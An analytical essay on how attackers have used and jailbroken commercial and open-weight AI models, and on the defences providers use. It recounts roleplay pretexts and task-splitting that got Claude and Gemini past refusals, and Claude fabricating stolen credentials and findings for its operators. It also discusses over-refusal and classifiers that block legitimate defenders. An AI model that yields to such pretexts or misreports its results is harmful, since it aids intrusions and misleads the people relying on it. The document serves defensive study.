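Most of what outsiders know about real attacks with AI comes from AI companies and security firms, which publish accounts of misuse they have caught. A good account can show that an attacker used a model and what they used it for. Showing that the model let the attacker do something new is much harder, because nobody can see how the same attacker would have done without it.

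### Spies posing as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and banned the accounts as it found them.

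The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this roleplay the key to getting Claude's help. The group's software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to those tasks without the cover story. The roleplay's separate effect is therefore unknown, as it is in the roleplay experiments, which also combined the role with other changes.

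Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to exploitation and the choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The 80% to 90% figure is a share of labour and doesn't measure added ability. A well-funded state group could presumably have hired people to do much of the same work. Anthropic also inferred the figure from the pace and pattern of requests to Claude, so it may leave out work the group did elsewhere.

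The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools, which suggests that Claude didn't give it a new kind of attack. Claude does seem to have helped the group work faster and handle more targets at once. At the campaign's peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude's mistakes reduced that gain. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting stolen passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gave no error rate, so outsiders can't work out how much time the checking took.

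Outsiders can't check much else either, because Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders recognise the same attackers). It did publish indicators for several groups in its 2026 report.

### Students, competitors and experts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) has the best record of how a model responded before and after a user claimed a false role. A hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on an already compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. Google adds in a shorter account of the case that the hacker kept using this pretext for several weeks.

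This shows that a model can give help it had just refused after a user claims a false role, outside a laboratory as well as in one. It is much weaker evidence that the model made the hacker more capable, because Google doesn't report whether the information worked or whether the hacker could have found it in an ordinary textbook.

An Iranian state-sponsored group met refusals from Gemini while researching custom malware, so its members claimed to be finishing a university project or writing an article about cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't describe what Gemini gave them afterwards. The group had recently advanced from public tools to custom malware, but Gemini's part in that is unclear. One member exposed the address of the group's control server and an encryption key by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained them, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

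In 2026, another state-linked group told Gemini to act as a security expert while looking for flaws in routers and similar devices, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google doesn't say whether Gemini had refused before, or whether the group found any flaws. The group may have used the role as much to improve the answers as to get past a refusal.

The same report contains better evidence that AI helped attackers find a new flaw. Criminals were planning a mass attack using a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google has high confidence that a model helped discover the flaw and write the exploit. The code had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, both typical of AI output. These features are stronger evidence that a model wrote the code than that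 it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini and didn't identify another, so it's unclear whether the criminals needed a jailbreak.

### Trim and Kriminal

In March 2026, Trim, a newcomer to a Russian-language crime forum, posted a guide to getting past Claude Opus's refusals. In June, Trim returned with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, reports that the tool used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious findings and an open-weight model, GLM-5, to write reports. It could scan a site and produce a report in under ten minutes.

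The tool also contained 14 conventional scanning programs, which anyone could run without Claude. Maor does not report scanning the same sites with and without Claude, which would test how much Claude added.

Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, describes the tool as "commercially deployed" but reports no sales and no victims. Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and still looking for partners to make money from it. Trim also claimed that one of the jailbreaks worked 90% of the time, but this figure is little more than advertising, since Trim was openly trying to build a reputation on the forum. The case is good evidence that criminals are building products on jailbroken commercial models, but not that those products have made anyone a better hacker.

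Kriminal is a chatbot sold to criminals by subscription. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, by Todd, reports that researchers at the security firm ThreatDown found it to be a jailbroken version of another company's model, which its operators deny. The service's code listed Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as its main model, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when asked. Models can misidentify themselves, so the chatbot's answer would be weak evidence alone, but it matches the code. The chatbot also revealed standing instructions to answer without restrictions.

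The code also mentioned Claude, but ThreatDown couldn't tell how Kriminal would have got access to it, and the chatbot's answers didn't confirm its use in the same way.

These findings are about Kriminal's supplier and don't show what its customers achieved. The service advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified these figures. If they are accurate, they give an average of about eight messages per user, which is not enough for much hacking.

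ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a similar criminal toolkit that predates Kriminal. Its sellers advertised custom-built AI but used stolen keys to run it on public models, including Gemini.

### Renting a jailbroken model or running an unrestricted one

An attacker who wants a model that doesn't refuse can buy access to a jailbroken commercial one or run an open-weight one with its refusals removed.

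| | Jailbroken commercial model | Unrestricted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4 for a black-market Claude key, or $12.99 to $99 a month for Kriminal's paid plans | About $3 an hour for a rented server |
| Quality | Often a stronger model, but the jailbreak can fail or make answers worse | Usually a weaker model, but it rarely refuses |
| Monitoring | The provider can examine requests and answers | The developer sees nothing if the attacker runs the model privately |
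| Bans | The provider can close the account or cancel the key | Nobody can take back downloaded weights |

The first price and the server price come from Trim's guide. Kriminal's paid plans cost about 5 to 6.5 cents a message, so an hour of server time costs as much as roughly 46 to 60 messages. A subscription is therefore cheaper for someone who asks occasional questions, while a server may be cheaper for an agent that sends requests all day. The $4 key is hard to compare because the buyer can't tell how long it will work before its owner or the provider cancels it.

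Trim recommended the unrestricted model as a last resort when Claude kept refusing. An experienced user with access to both apparently preferred Claude, which fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models are several months behind in security work.

Buyers may not get the model they paid for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude", sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

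Attackers can also make bans less effective by using stolen AI keys, which make their activity look like the key owner's. Some attackers in Anthropic's report switched to a victim's keys partway through an attack, so the victim also paid for the computing.

Attackers who use an open-weight model keep their requests private only if they run it themselves. In 2025, Russian government-backed hackers used malware in Ukraine that requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through Hugging Face's service, which exposed the requests to an outside company. Google Threat Intelligence Group said the hackers probably used stolen access tokens.

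Google doesn't describe this Qwen model as unrestricted, and the malware may not have needed an unrestricted one. It requested commands for collecting system information and copying documents, which resemble routine computer administration. Malware developers normally write such commands into the program themselves, so the model probably made the malware more flexible rather than giving it a new ability.

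### One hacktivist and 42 targets

Anthropic's 2026 report has stronger evidence that AI helps attackers operate at larger scale. It covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of them and ran the campaign for a month using stolen AI keys. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the WordPress website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites.

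Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for the amount of work involved, but it's a judgement about hackers in general, and nobody knows what this activist could do alone.

Another case involves a group of Chinese-speaking operators, including at least two undergraduates. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students weren't beginners, although Anthropic presents its cases as evidence that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

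Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to each attacker's speed, scale and depth, but it has no measurements of how the same attackers performed without AI. It found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. It also found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

The cases give much more detail about what Claude did than about how the attackers got it to comply. Some attackers may have needed a jailbreak, while others may have asked for technical work that Claude doesn't usually refuse, so the harm in these cases can't simply be attributed to jailbreaks.

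### An attack without a human operator

By November 2026, Google had found what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that looked for flaws in newly updated software, wrote exploits for them and launched them automatically. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

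A year earlier, the spies had to check Claude's work because it reported false findings. The new system shows that some attackers no longer need a person to do that checking, at least for this kind of attack. People still had to build the system, and Google notes that such tools are noisy and leave plenty of evidence.

The system combined frontier models with models the attackers hosted themselves. Otto doesn't name the models or say whether anyone had jailbroken them or removed their refusals, so although the attack shows what AI can add, we can't tell how much of that depended on getting past safeguards.

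AI-written exploits also often fail. The makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

### The attackers nobody catches

Individual cases are a poor guide to how common or successful misuse is. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel ones.

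Anthropic has also studied a broader group, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), which puts the share at 67.3%. But the group includes only people Anthropic caught, and the figure doesn't show whether the malware worked or whether they could have written it without Claude.

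Attackers who run their own models are largely missing from such reports because no AI company can see their requests. The public record therefore probably overstates the importance of jailbroken commercial models relative to unrestricted open-weight ones. It may also leave out the most careful users of commercial models.

The publishers have their own interests. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and AI companies want to show that they catch misuse. Anthropic also used its 2025 report to argue that defenders should adopt AI. These interests don't make the facts false. Anthropic's account of Claude fabricating results is more believable because it makes the attack look less impressive.

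Counts of attacks across the internet avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on one company's customers. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but better detection could also have raised the count. The totals also don't show which attackers used a model or whether its safeguards were intact.

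## What limits misuse once refusal fails?

If a hosted model fails to refuse, its developer can still screen requests and answers, keep records, ask for identification and close accounts, because the model runs on the developer's own computers. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it decides whether to use these controls. A company that hosts one can add filters, but an attacker can download the same weights and run them without any.

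### Filters outside the model

A classifier is a separate program that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates how likely the content is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold the developer chose, the service blocks the exchange.

The same model produces both refusals and harmful answers, so a prompt that changes how it interprets a request can get a harmful answer instead of a refusal. A separate classifier doesn't have to answer the user, and a jailbreak that works on the model may not work on the classifier. The developer can also update the classifier after someone finds a new jailbreak, without retraining the model.

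The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes several kinds of misuse monitor. An ordinary language model instructed to look for misuse is easy to set up but expensive to run on every request. A model trained for this task is cheaper to run. A linear probe is cheaper still, because it looks for patterns in the internal activity of the model already answering the request. A probe might catch some roleplay requests that the model no longer refuses, because Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm stayed detectable inside the model. But developers usually have to retrain probes for each new version of a model.

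Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Even a small error rate can affect many defenders, because most users aren't attackers. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 legitimate security requests and 100 from attackers. If it blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the legitimate ones, it blocks 99 requests from attackers and 1,000 legitimate ones.

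Blocking a known jailbreak is weak evidence that a filter will stop the next one. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. But Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that got nearly all of its harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters on earlier models.

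A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can also miss an attack that the user has split into small, ordinary-looking tasks, as the spies who used Claude Code did. Providers therefore monitor accounts over time. A user who asks for increasingly specific exploit techniques within an hour may stand out even if no single question does. However, attackers can spread their questions over several accounts, and human reviewers are slow. Monitoring may also detect an attack too late to prevent harm, as it did in the spies' case.

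### One model with two sets of safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A penetration tester who gets less help from Fable than from Mythos is therefore running into Fable's safeguards.

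Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation, with Opus 4.8 still as the fallback. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. This can't be inferred from the lower count alone, because a laxer filter would also block fewer requests. Running the same attacks against both versions would be a better test.

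Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.2 to business customers through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. These customers don't need to join the verification programme. Anthropic limits what the product does instead of checking each customer's professional security credentials.

### Checking identity instead of trusting a claim

Anyone can type that a test is authorized, so in a verified access programme the provider checks who the user is before relaxing some safeguards on that account. One such programme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, has three tiers.

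| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
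| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access.

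Members get fewer blocks, but Anthropic warns that some permitted work may still trigger refusals, and it leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

OpenAI divides its Daybreak programme into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for advanced work such as penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations go through a business identity check and an eligibility review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and approval takes effect only when an administrator switches the access on.

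An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, the strongest model in the programme, but only for defensive work. OpenAI instead limits which models each type of member can use with fewer refusals. Blue members get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Red members get fewer refusals on Astra, and their organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger security model, requires separate approval.

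Identity checks still don't prove permission. A real penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them, and neither provider appears to check the contract behind every request. But the checks do mean that the provider knows whom to investigate and the user has an account and a reputation to lose. These safeguards work only if the verified person is the one using the account, which may be why both programmes require strong login security. A stolen key with Red Team Access would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

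### Who is left out?

Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can't apply for either company's offensive tier, even though their work may include developing exploits. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the resources to pass strict vetting. Anthropic offers small testing firms another route, but talented newcomers may not qualify because it requires a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certifications, and evidence of recent work.

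An approved security firm can't automatically use its access to serve clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, and it isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and directs firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme.

Some defenders may be unable to qualify because of where they are or whom they serve. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but a hospital in a country Anthropic considers risky still has to defend its network.

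During an incident like the one at Hugging Face, even a two-day wait for approval could use up much of the time analysts need, so an organisation has to join before an emergency.

Looser vetting would let in more of these people, but also more impostors. Applicants can fake credentials, and a trusted employee can become an insider threat. Nobody has published figures on how many legitimate applicants these programmes reject or how many attackers they admit, so it isn't clear whether the current rules are too strict or too lenient.

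### Judging the technical content

Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the security testing company Irregular, published *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* in February 2026. They found that three frontier models refused a request and then accepted one for the same actions with a different introduction. They proposed giving less weight to what users say about themselves and judging requests by their technical content, using five ratings.

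In a harmless example from the paper, a user asks a model to review a domain's DNS configuration, the records that direct visitors and email to the right servers. The model should suggest settings that make the records and emails harder to forge, or report the trade-offs if it is unsure.

| Dimension | Question | Rating for the DNS review |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the answer carry out? | None or almost none |
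| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user had bad intentions? | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the answer contain? | Practitioner, about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve security? | Significant |
| Expected frequency | How often do legitimate users ask for this? | Quite uncommon |

The framework leaves the decision to each organisation, because organisations tolerate different levels of risk. Linder and colleagues apply three sample policies. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it rules out the DNS review, which has medium offensive risk. The other two use all five ratings and allow it.

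The strict policy is flawed because it ignores how little the answer would help an attacker. By the framework's own reasoning, an answer's danger depends on how much it raises the chance of a successful attack and how harmful that attack would be. An answer that barely raises the chance therefore poses little danger, even if the attack could do serious harm. Linder and colleagues include this policy as an illustration and say it would block many useful defensive requests.

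The extra ratings can also separate requests that look equally risky. Another example is a request to stop a monitoring system from sending alerts about certain traffic. It has the same risk, complexity and frequency ratings as the DNS review. But it contributes slightly more to an attack and has less defensive benefit, so only the most permissive policy allows it.

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges two main limitations. Experts assigned the ratings by hand, a process a provider would need to automate. The framework also judges each request separately, so it can miss an attack divided into small steps. The experts sometimes disagreed, especially when rating how often legitimate users make a request.

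It also seems wrong to ignore stated intent altogether. A claim of good intentions is poor evidence because attackers have every reason to make one, but an admission of criminal intent is better evidence because few people would make one to get help. Anthropic's programme treats the two differently and prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from verified users. A provider could judge most requests by their technical content and still refuse when the user openly describes a crime.

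### Does the agent check what it is attacking?

An agent can often find information that the request leaves out. In their June 2026 benchmark, Jones and colleagues argue that an agent should examine the target before deciding whether to refuse. They propose that agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always allow attacks on obvious practice targets, and decide other cases by context.

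The benchmark contains 29 web challenges, all related to the four forbidden sectors. Agents almost never inspected a realistic site and then refused to attack it. GPT-5.2 refused most often, but only 13 of its 62 refusals followed an inspection, so most of its apparent caution was a reaction to the request.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's high utility score didn't reflect good judgement either. The model scored 74% on the researchers' measure, which combines skill and willingness, while the next model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 24%. Jones and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to its general tendency not to refuse, since it showed no special awareness of its surroundings.

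In the hardest set-up, the models worked with unmodified public websites and had to plan a vulnerability assessment without attacking anything. After seeing the first page, the models could recognise a real site in 44% to 98% of cases. Six models never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time and Nemotron Super 120B 4%. These low refusal rates are less worrying than those for actual attacks, because planning a test is a normal first step for a legitimate tester.

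The proposed ban is also too broad for some defenders. Hospitals and power companies hire people to attack their systems, and Anthropic's Specialized Access exists partly for such work. Inspecting a website can show that it belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital has agreed to a test. A provider could combine the two approaches by letting an agent test a hospital only from an account verified for that work. The benchmark covers only websites. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones it tested, so current agents may behave differently.

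### Making refusal harder to remove

None of these outside controls apply to someone who runs a model privately, so developers of open-weight models have to build protection into the weights. One approach is to make refusal harder to remove.

Most refusals are short and formulaic, which may help explain why a single internal direction can control them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues trained models to explain their reasons in detail before refusing, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the answer. After abliteration, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10%, while those of models without this training fell by 70% to 80%.

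The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the defence protects against one kind of edit. An attacker can fine-tune the model instead, or look for several refusal directions. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) examines whether safety training withstands this edit better when developers include it in pretraining. The study tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 100 prompts per version, and the measured refusals depended partly on the judge, so it doesn't establish whether the approach would protect a large model.

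### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't provide information it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times what models with earlier defences withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

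However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, such as search results. An agent with internet access could therefore recover some of what the developer had removed.

Filtering is harder for security because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming knowledge. Programmers who want to prevent SQL injection and attackers who want to use it both need to understand how a database can end up running a user's input as a command. A security patch that tells defenders what to fix also shows attackers what was broken. A model developer could remove malware and collections of finished exploits without much harm, but removing everything that explains how software fails would probably make the model worse at writing secure code.

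Filtering hacking tutorials out of a model's training data might not remove its ability to hack. The gpt-oss results suggest that hacking depends largely on general skill with code and tools, and a model could keep much of that skill without them. An agent can also test an exploit and correct its mistakes, which makes up for some missing knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says removing offensive security capabilities is still largely experimental. Nobody seems to have repeated the biology experiment with security data, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

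### Should developers release strong open models?

Open-weight models help the defenders that verified access leaves out. An independent researcher can use one without applying for access, and a company can analyse a break-in without sending its data to an outside provider, as Hugging Face did. No provider can withdraw the model during an investigation. Outsiders also could not have run most of the experiments on refusal directions without open weights.

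The same independence protects attackers, and the developer can't recall the weights if someone discovers a dangerous use. The developer should therefore decide whether to release them based on what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

Supporters of a release can't justify the first open model with a new ability, such as breaking into a hardened network, by arguing that similar open models already exist and the release adds little. They can make that argument for later releases, but it doesn't address the cumulative risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

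Delay is a possible compromise, because verified defenders can use a hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable one. As a step in this direction, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which often lacks paid security staff.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser suggests that a head start helps defenders but still leaves some flaws unfound. According to Pogorelec, a Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of flaw discovery. The engineer's statement comes from a partner in a product announcement, so it may be flattering, but it points to a limit of delaying releases. Defenders can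 fix the flaws today's model finds, but a stronger open model may later find others. Many organisations also take months to install fixes, so the delay would have to cover that time too.
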